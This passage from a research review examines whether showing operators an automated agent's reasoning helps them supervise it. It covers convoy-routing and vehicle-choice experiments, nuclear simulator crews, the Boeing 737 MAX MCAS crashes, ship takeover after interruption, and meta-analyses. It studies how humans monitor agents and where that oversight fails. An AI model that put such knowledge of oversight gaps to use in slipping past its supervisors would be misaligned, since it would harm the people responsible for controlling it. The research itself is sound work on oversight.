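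The uncertainty notes in Mercado's experiment concerned a particular input, such as the effect of fog on speed. An operator can consider the weather and the vehicle and decide whether the fog matters, but a general statement of confidence gives the operator nothing specific to investigate. That would explain why uncertainty notes helped people distinguish good plans from bad, whereas confidence statements mostly changed how readily they agreed.

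It would also explain why showing uncertainty can slow operators down and be unpopular with them. One of the displays in the 2016 experiment showed that the length of a search was unknown and that the agent was assuming the missing man would be found quickly. The operator then had to judge whether this assumption was reasonable. A plainer display would have left out the assumption, even though the agent would still have made it, and the operator would have had less to read and worry about. A low usability rating is therefore weak evidence against a display meant to make people think twice, although the extra seconds are a real drawback.

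Neither kind of information helps when the agent has overlooked something, and a statement of high confidence may even make the operator less likely to check.

### An operator who is asked

In the vehicle tasks, participants always know when they must decide. The screen shows the recommendation beside the alternative, and in the 2024 experiment anyone who didn't answer within 25 seconds got the mission wrong. Participants also learned after each mission whether they and the aid had been right. Since one recommendation in four was bad, they had plenty of practice at spotting mistakes and good reason to expect more.

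A pilot supervising delivery drones has a harder task than the participants did. The system carries out deliveries without needing approval, so a bad decision goes ahead if the pilot stops watching. A pilot who notices the problem still has to work out what to do next. Participants who rejected a bad Plan A automatically got the correct Plan B, so they could never replace one bad plan with another.

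These experiments therefore test whether an attentive operator can judge a recommendation, which is one part of the out-of-the-loop problem. Their results apply most to systems that must get approval before they act. In such a system, transparency will probably help the operator approve good plans, perhaps faster. It may also help the operator reject bad ones, especially if the explanation is accurate and the operator knows something the agent doesn't.

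These experiments give little reason to expect that transparency will help an operator who has stopped watching. Participants who were attending to the task and could see the agent's reasoning still accepted 19% of the bad plans in Mercado's experiment and about 27% in the 2024 one. An inattentive operator with the same display would probably do worse. Gegoff and colleagues found that rejection dropped when the aid was more reliable, which is consistent with this, though nobody in these experiments worked with an agent that fails once in a thousand missions.

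A different kind of display might still help by drawing operators' attention back to the task, but an experiment can't test this if the task already draws their attention to every decision. Researchers could change the vehicle task so that Plan A goes ahead unless the operator stops it and the only bad plan comes after an hour of good ones. They could then see whether operators look at the explanation in time to use it.

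## Whether leaving information out keeps operators more alert

Supporters of filtering expect operators to pay closer attention when a display leaves out what they don't need. Two experiments with RoboLeader, the agent that recommends routes for a convoy, seem to support them. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports that participants caught more of RoboLeader's mistakes when its messages gave a reason, but lost much of that benefit when the messages also gave the age of the information. Too much information may have caused the loss, but the extra detail was a single number, and participants may not have known what to do with it.

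### Eighteen route changes

Each participant supervised three vehicles (their own, an unmanned ground vehicle and a drone) as they moved through a simulated town on three missions of about half an hour each. RoboLeader recommended six route changes per mission, two of which were wrong. Icons on the map marked possible hazards on the planned route, such as a bomb or dense fog. Messages from a commander then either confirmed the hazard or reported that the route was clear. If the route was clear, the participant should have rejected the change.

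Participants also watched camera feeds from the vehicles, clicked on any hostile figures they saw, and answered 18 questions per mission about the situation. A message arrived about every 30 seconds, and some were for other units. Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge each recommendation, and the simulation then paused until they accepted or rejected it.

In Experiment 1, 20 people received only the recommendation, 20 also received the reason for it, and 20 received the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one, four or six hours. Wright and colleagues predicted that the reason would help, and that adding the age would overload people and undo some of the gain. The averages per person were:

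| Measure | No reason | Reason | Reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right recommendations rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct decisions, out of 18 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Time per decision | 7.6 s | 7.5 s | 8.1 s |
| Trust, from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Usability, from 8 to 56 | 46.8 | 40.8 | 45.8 |

The published averages for the two kinds of mistake don't quite add up to the totals, but the differences are small.

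People who saw the reason accepted about a third as many wrong recommendations as people who didn't (p = 0.001, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in a thousand experiments). People who also saw the age accepted more than twice as many as people who saw only the reason (p = 0.016). On average, they still accepted 0.6 fewer than the group with no explanation, but the standard error of that gap is about 0.7, so showing both the reason and the age may have been no better than showing neither.

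The effect on overall accuracy was much smaller. Accepting every recommendation would have produced 12 correct decisions out of 18, and the group with no explanation averaged only about two more. The group with plain reasons did better than that, but the improvement narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). Adding the age made no significant difference to accuracy.

Participants may not have seen accepting a wrong recommendation as much of a mistake. They knew only that the alternative route was at least as safe as the original, so a needless detour would not have seemed dangerous. Those given no reason for the change also had little basis for rejecting it. Wright and colleagues treat wrong acceptances as a sign of complacency, but some may have been reasonable caution.

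Participants also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Eight participants accepted all six wrong recommendations, and six of them were in the group with no explanation. Twelve participants got all 18 decisions right, and half of them had seen the age of every report, so the extra number didn't confuse everyone.

The group that made the best decisions gave RoboLeader the lowest ratings for trust and usability. Their trust was significantly lower than that of the group that saw the age, although the overall effect on trust was not significant. Wright and colleagues take this to mean that people with plain reasons were more critical of the agent. But participants filled in the questionnaire after the missions, so they may have trusted the agent less because they had caught more of its mistakes.

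Decision times are harder to interpret. Wright and colleagues suggested that quickly accepting a wrong recommendation might indicate complacency, because the participant had spent less time thinking. Participants given plain reasons took about 6 seconds to accept a wrong recommendation, while the other two groups took about 8. By that standard, the group given plain reasons was the most complacent when it accepted wrong recommendations, even though it did so least often. But decisions can also be quick because the message is clear, or slow because the participant is confused.

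### When the map showed both routes

Experiment 2 had 60 new participants, who could also see the hazards on the alternative route. The explanations became longer to match. They listed every hazard on both routes and whether the agent had given it high, medium or low weight, and the fullest messages added the age of each report. This time the kind of message made no significant difference to the decisions:

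| Measure | No reason | Reasons | Reasons and ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Right recommendations rejected, out of 12 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Correct decisions, out of 18 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| Time per decision | 10.9 s | 12.5 s | 12.5 s |

When given no explanation, people accepted far fewer wrong recommendations than in Experiment 1 (p < 0.001). Wright and colleagues call this strong evidence that knowing more about the surroundings reduces complacency. But participants also rejected several times as many good recommendations, and none of the groups did much better than someone would have done by accepting every recommendation.

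The extra information seems to have made people more sceptical without making them better judges. Going by the group averages, the sensitivity of people given no explanation was about 1.4 in Experiment 1 and 1.5 in Experiment 2, while their bias moved from −0.8, a strong inclination to agree, to 0.2, a slight inclination to disagree. Among people given plain reasons, sensitivity was lower in Experiment 2, at about 1.5 compared with 2.2.

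The two experiments had different participants and different messages, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the map. Explanations may have mattered less in the second experiment because people without them were already rejecting five of the six wrong recommendations, which left little room for improvement. Their main mistake was now rejecting good advice, and the explanations didn't help with that.

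The decision also differed between the two experiments. In Experiment 1, a participant could read that RoboLeader recommended a change to avoid a possible bomb, remember that the commander had reported the road clear, and reject the change. The map already showed the hazard, so the stated reason probably helped by connecting the hazard to the recommendation. In Experiment 2, the participant had to compare several hazards on two routes. An explanation showed that the agent gave a sniper medium weight and fog low weight, but the participant still had to judge whether those weights were right.

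Trust didn't vary with the kind of message in Experiment 2, but it was generally lower than in Experiment 1. Wright (2016) notes in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, a dissertation on the same experiments, that people who could see hazards on both routes reported lower trust and usability. Only the group given plain reasons had about the same trust in both experiments.

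Explanations may help people more if they are already inclined to check the agent's recommendations. In Experiment 2, participants who scored low on a questionnaire about their potential for complacency rejected more wrong recommendations than high scorers did, but only when they saw the agent's reasons. However, scores on the same questionnaire predicted no such difference in Experiment 1, and one of the comparisons in Experiment 2 included only five low scorers. Wright and colleagues also tested many such differences, so this one needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

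### Workload and eye movements

In Experiment 1, showing people the age of the information didn't significantly raise their workload, which suggests that it didn't overload them. People who saw the age reported less frustration than those who saw only the reason (34 compared with 49) and less time pressure (46 compared with 62), although neither difference met the strict threshold that Wright and colleagues set for testing six ratings at once.

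The other tasks did not suffer either. All three groups found about 45 hostile figures, and the group that saw the age scored highest on questions about what was around the convoy. Wright and colleagues suspect that these participants watched their surroundings more closely because they were neglecting the route decisions. If so, their attention had shifted to another task, which is different from a general loss of alertness.

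Wright and colleagues also used an eye tracker to estimate workload from participants' pupil size and from how many times, and for how long, their eyes settled on a point. They had complete eye data from only 36 of the 60 people in Experiment 1, and found no significant differences between the groups.

In Experiment 2, with data from 52 people, pupils averaged 3.77 mm in the group with no explanation, 3.43 mm with reasons, and 3.48 mm with reasons and ages. Pupils were significantly larger without an explanation than with one (p = 0.045). The number and length of fixations again did not differ significantly.

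The narrower pupils may mean that explanations made the task easier. But pupils also widen with interest, so people may have been less engaged. Long fixations are ambiguous too, because people stare longer both when they think hard and when they daydream. The results give no sign that explanations overloaded anyone, but they are weak evidence that explanations kept people alert.

These measures were also averages over whole missions, so they can't show whether a participant read the age of a report before deciding, or went back to check the commander's message. A useful analysis would measure how long each person looked at those two items after a recommendation appeared. This would distinguish participants who read both items but had trouble using the information, and so accepted bad advice, from those who had stopped checking.

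### Too much information or unclear information

Information is excessive when operators can't take it all in before they have to act, as may happen with forty clear instrument readings during an emergency. It is ambiguous when they can take it in but can't tell what it means for their decision, as may happen with "four hours old" even when it is the only thing on the screen.

The age of the agent's information in Experiment 1 looks much more like ambiguous information. It added one number to a short message, and Wright and colleagues had expected a negligible difference in reading time. Participants could also take as long as they liked after acknowledging the recommendation. They knew the number showed how long ago the agent had received its information, but nobody had taught them how to use it. Wright and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that people may have interpreted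 the number differently depending on their experience.

They still alternate between the two explanations, describing participants as overwhelmed by too much information in some places and blaming ambiguity in others. Workload did not rise, which supports ambiguity. Half of the perfect scores came from people who saw the age, which may also support it, since the group would contain both excellent and poor results if some people used the number well and others misread it. But with only 20 people per group, that pattern could easily be chance.

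Another possibility is that the report's age made bad advice more convincing. A one-hour-old report sounds fresh, and a participant might have believed it over the commander's message that the road was clear. In that case, the participant understood the number but drew the wrong conclusion from it, rather than finding it ambiguous. The higher trust in that group fits this explanation. Researchers could test it by comparing how often people accept wrong advice based on one-hour-old and six-hour-old reports, since only the fresh ones should be persuasive.

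Experiment 2 supports overload slightly more, because its fullest messages gave a weight and an age for each of several hazards. People who received these messages found about 40 hostile figures on average, compared with 48 for people who got the reasons without the ages (p = 0.052). Nobody prompted them to look for the figures, so this is the experiments' closest measure of whether extra detail makes people less alert. But the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance, and again, people might not have known how to use the extra detail.

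If the problem is too much information, the designer should remove some. If the problem is ambiguity, the designer could keep the report's age and teach operators a rule for using it, such as ignoring any report older than the commander's latest message. The software could also apply the rule itself and mark those reports as out of date.

The results do support a modest form of filtering. The commander's messages already gave participants what they needed to make the right decision, so the age was unlikely to change what they should do. By Horvitz and Barry's test, showing the age probably had no value, and a good filter would have left it out. But this supports only removing details that operators can't use. A short display of useful details might be no better than a long one.

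### A cleaner test of filtering

Neither RoboLeader experiment tested a filter. The screen showed the map, the camera feeds, the commander's messages and messages for other units whichever explanation people received. Wright and colleagues had included the messages for other units as noise, which a filter would have removed first.

The same simulator could therefore test filtering directly. Half of the participants would see every message, and the other half only those meant for them. Within each half, some people would learn a rule for using the age of a report. This would vary the number of messages and their ambiguity separately. If removing the irrelevant messages helped whether or not people knew the rule, the full display showed too many messages. If the rule helped equally with either display, the problem was ambiguity.

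The researchers would also need to test whether any benefit comes from which messages the filter removes or only from the shorter display. Another group could see an equally short display with messages removed at random. If that group did as well as the group with the filter, the filter's choice of messages wouldn't matter much. The experiment should include cases where the filter hides a message that turns out to be important, because otherwise it would measure only the benefits of filtering.

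The experiment would also need an event that no message announced, such as a vehicle stopping, to measure alertness. Five of the 149 people recruited for the two experiments fell asleep during their sessions, even though messages arrived every half a minute. Wright and colleagues left them out of the analysis, as most researchers would, but a study of alertness should at least report which display each of them was watching.

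### Letting operators ask for more

In 2025, Tatasciore and colleagues tested filtering on request, which they call adaptable transparency, in a version of their vehicle-choice task where the aid was right 80% of the time. They hoped that people who chose to see the aid's calculations would study them more carefully than people who got them automatically, and would therefore reject more bad recommendations.

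In the first experiment, 73 students did 100 missions with a fixed level of detail, which was low in half of the missions and high in the other half, in random order. They did another 50 missions in which they chose the level themselves. Before each mission, they had six seconds to look at the situation and then rated how difficult it seemed. In the missions where they chose the level, they did so at this point, before seeing the aid's recommendation.

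Participants asked for the fuller display on 39% of these missions. Twelve people never asked for it and four always did. They asked more often when a mission seemed difficult. The average difficulty rating was 5.5 out of 10 when they chose the fuller display and 3.9 when they didn't. Raising the amount of money at stake did not significantly change how often they asked.

Choosing the level of detail did not make people more accurate. They accepted 91% of good recommendations when they could choose, compared with 92% when they always had the fuller display and 88% when they always had the plainer one. How many bad recommendations they rejected and how well they told good from bad did not differ significantly. They also rated their workload higher after missions where they had to choose, perhaps because choosing was an extra task.

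Since participants chose before they saw the recommendation, they could ask for more detail because a mission looked hard, but not because the advice looked wrong. The second experiment removed this restriction. Its 88 students did 50 missions with each fixed display and 50 with the plainer display plus a button that revealed the rest at any time, so they could ask to see the aid's calculations if its advice made them suspicious.

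They used the button on 43% of missions, though 21 people never used it and 12 used it every time. The results were otherwise much the same. People with the button accepted more good recommendations than would be expected with the plainer display alone, but did not reject more bad ones. Their overall accuracy was no better than with either fixed display. Workload did not differ significantly this time, and they trusted the aid slightly more than with the plainer display alone.

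Tatasciore and colleagues are cautious about concluding that people asked for too little detail, because people chose the fuller display for harder missions, where they would probably have made more mistakes anyway. A simple comparison of missions with and without the extra detail therefore can't show whether it helped. To find out, the researchers could grant a random half of the requests and compare the results on missions where people had asked for more.

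The fuller display had little advantage even when people always saw it, so designers can probably hide this kind of detail behind a button without much loss, at least when the aid is usually right. The results don't show that hiding it makes people more attentive.

Tatasciore and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which some people could request explanations when they wanted them, while others had to step through all of them in a fixed order. People who could choose asked for the fuller explanation on 68% of trials. They decided faster and trusted the agent more than the others, with similar accuracy. However, they were faster than people using a slow display, which forced them to go through every explanation.

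In these experiments, as in Akash and colleagues' test of an adaptive display, selecting what to show sometimes saved time but didn't lead to better decisions than the best fixed display.

Operators may also be less willing to ask for detail at work than they were in the laboratory. People in a pilot study were more reluctant to choose the fuller display than expected, so Tatasciore and colleagues made sure it appeared immediately and didn't clutter the screen. People still left it hidden on more than half of the missions. In a real control system, the same information might take several seconds to load and then cover part of the map.

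## Whether transparency helps operators monitor and take over

Supervisors usually have to notice a problem without a prompt and sometimes have to take control, unlike the participants in the vehicle and convoy tasks. In some of the most realistic experiments on this, run in a nuclear plant simulator, transparency helped crews with one kind of automation but not another.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

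*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews. In the first two, the crews ran the plant with help from automation that acted on particular components. This automation included controllers, which hold a quantity such as a water level steady, and interlocks, which block an action until it is safe. Operators often can't see what such automation is doing, so they may see a valve close without knowing why.

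The transparent displays showed the automation's activity next to the component it was acting on. Crews also had separate displays for following the controllers and automatic programs in detail, and received verbal messages about what the automation was doing. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments, reports that with more transparency these crews responded faster to minor and major upsets, noticed more deviations in the process, and did better at goals such as completing a start-up sequence. They also rated the work as less complex.

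The crews' awareness improved less consistently. In the first experiment, the system indicated which equipment had failed but not why, and crews performed better without rating their awareness any higher. The gain in performance may not have depended on awareness, or the self-rating questionnaire may have missed a real improvement. In the second experiment, crews rated their awareness higher when the verbal messages also gave the cause of the failure.

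In the third experiment, an agent carried out the procedures for starting the plant from cold. The crew monitored the agent and intervened when something interrupted it. With the plainer interface, they had to infer the agent's progress from the plant's readings. With the transparent one, two additional displays showed the part of the sequence the agent was executing, its list of actions, its earlier activities and any alerts.

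The extra displays did not change the crews' awareness, workload or success in reaching their goals. Crews who had them also detected fewer process deviations and checked the plant's information less. Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that transparency seems to work for automated components, but that designers should be cautious about extending it to agents. This weakens the case for transparency as a remedy, because crews watching an agent run the whole plant are the most fully out of the loop.

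### Why the agent displays may have failed

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that crews struggled to monitor the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. In the earlier experiments, operators could see a pump's state and the automation's activity in one glance, but in the third experiment they had to look away from the process to read about the agent.

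Placement can't be the whole explanation, since the first two experiments also used some separate displays and the crews still benefited. Another difference is that crews operated the plant in the first two experiments but mostly watched in the third. Supporters of active control would expect a display to do little for people who only watch. However, the crews with the plainer interface were watching too, so passivity might explain why the extra displays didn't help, but not why crews who had them noticed less.

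Seeing the agent work through its list correctly on the displays may also have made the crews feel less need to check the plant, much as Loft's participants used their calculator less when they could see the aid's reasoning. But an agent can complete every step on its list while a pump it has started fails to deliver water. A display of the agent's progress would show only that the pump had started, so the crew would need the plant's own readings to detect the failure.

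Distraction and reassurance call for different remedies. If the agent's displays distracted the crews, designers could move the same information next to the components. That would do little for a crew that had stopped checking because all seemed well. Eye tracking could help distinguish the two explanations, because distracted operators would look at the agent's displays a lot, while reassured operators would look less at everything. A further experiment could vary only where the information appears.

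### The Boeing 737 MAX

Hiding automation can be much worse than explaining it badly. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) discusses the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8. This model's larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wing, which made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply after take-off and risk a stall. Boeing added a program, MCAS, that pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser at the tail, so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s.

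MCAS acted without alerting the pilots, and Boeing left it out of the flight crew's manual and the training for pilots switching to the new model. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply, so MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots fought automation whose workings they couldn't see or understand. Boeing had considered a warning light for MCAS failure but later merged it with another system's indicator.

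Skraaning and colleagues don't conclude that every automated system should show people how it works. Electronic stability control in cars, for example, corrects skids without the driver's involvement and saves thousands of lives a year, and they see little reason to show drivers how it works. They also warn that operators given too much insight into automation may become overloaded and neglect their main task.

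Stability control can operate silently because the driver never has to take over from it. Boeing wrongly assumed the same about MCAS. Skraaning and colleagues speculate that a silent MCAS might have been safe if it had required several sensors to agree. Reliability can therefore sometimes make transparency unnecessary, but only if the designers judge that reliability correctly. The crashes don't prove that a better display would have saved the aircraft, since the pilots had little time and many other warnings. But they are consistent with the first two nuclear experiments, in which showing crews what a narrow automatic function was doing helped them manage it.

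### Watching without taking control

In six of the 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, participants only had to monitor. Two of these experiments used self-driving vehicles, one used an automated wingman for a pilot, and three used the Autonomous Squad Member, the US Army's robot for infantry squads. In those three, participants followed the simulated robot on a video feed and looked out for threats around it, but didn't have to correct it.

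The robot's displays used small icons for its goals, priorities and expected losses. A red box beside a clock, for instance, meant an expected loss of time. In one experiment, more of this information improved participants' understanding and predictions, but they also looked at the display for longer, which van de Merwe and colleagues take as a sign of extra mental processing.

A later experiment by Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, which also examined the robot's reliability, was less encouraging. Participants who could see the factors behind the robot's icons were no more aware of the situation than those who saw only the icons. In one of the squad robot experiments, transparency made no difference to awareness, workload or performance. However, participants didn't get worse at spotting targets around the robot, a possible concern given that the nuclear crews missed deviations in their plant.

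Participants who can't stop a robot have little reason to care why it turned left, so they may ignore an explanation they would have used if they had been responsible for the outcome. These experiments could therefore understate how much transparency helps a working supervisor, but they also can't show that it helps a supervisor take over.

Van de Merwe also tested transparency with navigators in his doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, which concerns ships that avoid collisions by themselves. He observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information they used, then developed displays in workshops with five. In the final experiment, 34 navigators interpreted information from a system for avoiding collisions and groundings (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness,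 Mental Workload*). Van de Merwe reports that transparency affected their awareness and task performance but not their workload, and he takes this as support for showing supervisors a system's reasoning.

The 2022 review suggests that such a display could put a box around each object the system has detected, label the object's type, mark the risk of collision, and compare possible routes by fuel, time and safety. Boxes on a picture of the sea have an advantage over a list of reasons, because a navigator who sees a fishing boat with no box around it knows at once that the system has missed it, even though the system can't report the error itself. The navigator has to be able to see the boat by some other means, such as a camera or the window.

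This is better evidence than another study of students because the participants were professional navigators. But the experimenters asked them to interpret the display, so they were paying attention to it from the start, whereas a navigator six hours into a quiet night watch might not be.

### Supervisors who take the controls

Only five of the 17 experiments, including the nuclear study, had participants both monitor and operate the system. In another of the five, by Guznov and colleagues, participants supervised a simple robot on a track and put it back whenever it strayed. The robot's shorter messages described what it had seen and what it was doing, such as turning left because of an obstacle on the right. The longer ones added that it was doing so to avoid a collision.

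The longer messages raised workload without improving awareness or performance. The increase came mostly from ratings of physical demand, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading. This is weak evidence against transparency in general, because most people can guess that a robot turns away from an obstacle to avoid hitting it. But it shows that a message can meet the definition of a predicted outcome without giving the operator any new information.

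T. Chen, Campbell and colleagues had better results with participants who monitored several drones and steered them manually around hazards. Some could see a drone's past, present and projected flight path, or received messages about what it could and couldn't do for itself. In one message, the drone asked the operator to control its altitude and speed, and added that it could follow its flight path. Participants with this information had better awareness and lower workload. Some evidence also suggested that they began evasive manoeuvres sooner and found more of their search targets.

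This comes close to a successful takeover, and the message about altitude and speed probably helped by specifying exactly which part of the job the operator should take and which part to leave. An alarm with the same instruction might have worked just as well without revealing anything about the drone's reasoning. The researchers called the first of their two studies preliminary, and the same small team ran both.

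These experiments also differ from Endsley and Kiris's navigation task, in which the automation failed after people had got used to it. Guznov's robot strayed from the track repeatedly, so participants expected to intervene. A direct test would repeat the navigation failure with different levels of transparency.

### Coming back after an interruption

*Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018) reports an experiment that simulated an emergency takeover more closely. The experiment involved dynamic positioning, in which a computer controls a ship's thrusters to hold the ship in place, for example during deep-water drilling. If a sensor or thruster fails, the ship can drift, and the operator may have to take over before it hits something.

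The 22 students in the study monitored nine readings, such as wind strength, thruster power and distance from the set position. Each scenario lasted about five minutes. In half of the scenarios, the students had to stop monitoring for about the last two minutes and do an unrelated attention task. Then a loud alarm sounded, and they had to judge the ship's state as quickly as possible and choose one of six responses, from "OK" through partial and full takeover to detaching the ship.

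In half of the interrupted scenarios and half of the uninterrupted ones, the display marked significant changes with arrows. If wave height had risen sharply, an upward arrow appeared next to it and stayed there after the reading had settled. The students still had to decide whether the changes mattered, using rules that they had learned and could look up. The averages were:

| Scenario | Correct responses | Time for a correct response | Mental effort, from 0 to 150 | Self-rated awareness |
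|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted, no arrows | 80% | 14.6 s | 50 | 64% |
| Uninterrupted, arrows | 70% | 14.8 s | 53 | 64% |
| Interrupted, no arrows | 58% | 26.4 s | 79 | 59% |
| Interrupted, arrows | 78% | 23.9 s | 67 | 65% |

The 14.8 seconds follows from the other published averages.

After an interruption, the arrows restored the students' accuracy almost to the level of people who had been watching throughout, and reduced their mental effort. They improved speed much less, and interrupted students with arrows still took about nine seconds longer than uninterrupted students without them. The arrows saved interrupted students 2.5 seconds, but the evidence for this is weak because the difference was significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in the expected direction.

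Van der Kleij and colleagues explain the remaining delay with a theory that divides recovery into two stages. People first have to remember what they were doing and why, and then find out what has changed. The arrows helped only with the second stage. A display that also reminded operators of their current goal and the ship's state before the interruption might shorten the first stage, but the experiment didn't test such a display.

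The arrows showed what had happened to the ship and its equipment while the operator was away, but not the agent's plans or reasoning. This is closer to the feedback that Norman wanted from the autopilot. It suggests that an operator who has to take over suddenly may need recent history more than an explanation. None of the three SAT levels specifically requires this history, although Christoffersen and Woods' idea of observability could include it.

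Even in this experiment, nobody took control of the ship, because the scenario ended when the student pressed the "Full takeover" button. The alarm also meant that students did not have to notice the problem themselves. The experiment therefore shows that a display can help people understand a situation they have lost track of, but it does not show that a display helps them detect a failure or bring a drifting ship back under control.

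### Watching more than one agent

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, combined a version of this ship task with a task of choosing unmanned vehicles. Unusually, they also tried to measure how far out of the loop people felt. After each set of tasks, students answered four questions about how much trouble they had following the program's execution, finding the components it needed, knowing the effects of its steps, and knowing whether it had caused any deviations. The questions came from Jamieson and Skraaning's study of nuclear crews.

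In the first experiment, 12 students worked with one agent at a time or two at once, and the total number of tasks stayed the same. In the second, 22 students used displays with less or more transparency. The averages below combine pairs of identical and different agents:

| Measure | One agent | Two agents | Less transparency | More transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 39.8 | 48.3 | 42.1 | 36.4 |
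| Self-rated awareness | 25.0 | 16.6 | 17.5 | 22.6 |
| Feeling out of the loop | 12.7 | 15.9 | 13.8 | 11.8 |
| Correct answers | not reported | not reported | about 75% | 82% |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Students who supervised two agents at once felt further out of the loop, and transparency reduced that feeling. Going by the averages, transparency undid a little over half the harm caused by a second agent, though different students took part in the two experiments.

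The fuller displays also did some of the students' work, so these results are weaker evidence for transparency than they appear. For the vehicles, both displays gave the formulas for scoring each option, but the fuller one also showed the calculation. For the ship, the plainer display only flagged abnormal readings, while the fuller one analysed them to help with the diagnosis. Under the scheme of Parasuraman and colleagues, that automates more of the analysis. This help would be useful in a working system, but it means the students may have done better without understanding the agent any better.

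The ratings also measure how easy an agent feels to follow, so a complacent operator could report no trouble and still miss the agent's next failure. To find out whether the scale predicts how well operators take over, researchers would have to give it to them just before the automation fails and see whether those with worse scores recover worse.

### What the reviews found

Researchers have reviewed this evidence several times. In 2017, Bhaskara concluded from five experiments that some transparency seemed to improve performance but too much could make it worse. The claim about too much transparency relies on the convoy experiments, where unclear information explains the results at least as well as too much information does. Only one of the five experiments measured situation awareness.

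Van de Merwe and colleagues describe two reviews from 2020 that each covered five experiments and had two in common. Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft found emerging evidence that transparency helps people use automation accurately, but greater transparency did not consistently improve performance. Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson judged the evidence for four models of transparency, including the SAT model, largely incomplete or inconclusive.

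Skraaning and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the SAT model that year. Experimenters had assigned the same kind of information to different levels in different displays, so two studies of "level 2" might not test the same thing. Skraaning and colleagues described the effects on awareness as sparse and weak, and called for more experiments with a control group that sees no transparency information.

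Van de Merwe and colleagues searched more widely. They started with 1,714 search results, removed duplicates, and applied their criteria until 17 experiments remained, nine of them military. They then sorted the experiments by what the participants had to do:

| Participants' role | Experiments | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering proposals | 6 | Measured in one, with mixed results | No change | Mostly better decisions, mixed response times |
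| Supervising, with some manual control | 5 | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower or unchanged | Often better, but worse at noticing deviations with the plant-wide agent |
| Monitoring only | 6 | Mixed | Mixed | Measured in one, with no change |

They expect transparency to help people who answer proposals and people who supervise, without adding workload, but find the picture unclear for people who only monitor. Much of the research on recommendations is consistent with the expected benefit for people who answer proposals. The expected benefit for supervisors rests on very few studies. Most of the clear evidence for it comes from the first two nuclear experiments and the drone studies, so a designer of a plant-wide agent can't rely on it much.

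The table also suggests that transparency works best for people who have a use for the information. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) reports that, in simulations where people and agents worked together, the effects of transparency and explanations depended on how much the person and the agent relied on each other. It also reports early evidence that acting jointly helped people calibrate their trust. If this holds for supervisors, transparency would complement an active role but could not replace it.

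The review has several weaknesses, most of which van de Merwe and colleagues acknowledge. In 12 of the 17 experiments, the participants were not experts in the task. Four used experts, but in two of these the experts were car drivers. Of the other two, one used nuclear operators and the other used airline pilots. The number of participants ranged from 10 to 176.

The experiments also measured different things as situation awareness. They used SAGAT's questions, SART's self-ratings, ratings of confidence, or questions about the process. In one experiment, on a helicopter crew working with drones, transparency improved SAGAT scores but not SART ratings. Only five of the 17 experiments measured awareness, workload and performance together, so there is little evidence on whether better awareness leads to better performance.

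In all 17 experiments, each display showed everything in the previous one plus more information. If the fullest display does best, the reason could be the last item added or the combination of items. The review also left out technical reports, so it probably excluded the US Army's report on the convoy experiments, which contains some of the least favourable evidence.

Counting results for and against transparency doesn't measure the size of its effect. Van de Merwe and colleagues couldn't combine effect sizes because many papers reported too few statistics. A meta-analysis combines them, giving more weight to the more precise experiments. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) did this in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* to improve models of human performance. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and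 could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

Transparency could still affect performance despite the near-zero average, because the average covers quite different displays, and some may help while others distract. The nuclear experiments suggest that this can happen even in the same simulator. But these ten studies don't support the claim that transparency generally improves performance, because their average isn't clearly above zero.

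### Whether transparency adds to workload

The most consistent result is that transparency rarely increased workload. Only two of the 17 experiments found an increase, although critics of transparency expect extra information to burden operators. One was the squad robot experiment in which participants looked at the display for longer, and the other was Guznov's, which involved extra reading. The other experiments that reported workload found no change or a reduction. Nuclear crews, pilots with an automated wingman and T. Chen's drone operators all reported lower workload with more transparency.

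This makes it unlikely that transparency usually overloads people, though many of the experiments were too small to rule out a moderate increase in workload. An experiment with 20 people in each of two groups has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. Experiments in which everyone tries both displays are more sensitive. Several experiments also found that workload fell, which makes an undetected general increase less likely.

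Low workload isn't always a good sign either. The nuclear crews with the agent displays reported no extra workload, yet they noticed less of what was happening in the plant. They may have looked at the new displays instead of the old ones, which would explain why they missed deviations without feeling that they were working harder.

Averages over a whole session can also hide how transparency affects operators when they return to the task. In the ship experiment, the arrows reduced mental effort after an interruption but slightly raised it when students had been watching throughout. Van der Kleij and colleagues therefore ask whether such support should appear only when an operator needs it. For example, a ship's computer could hide the arrows during normal monitoring and show them when an alarm calls the operator back.

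## Whether the findings apply to agents built on language models

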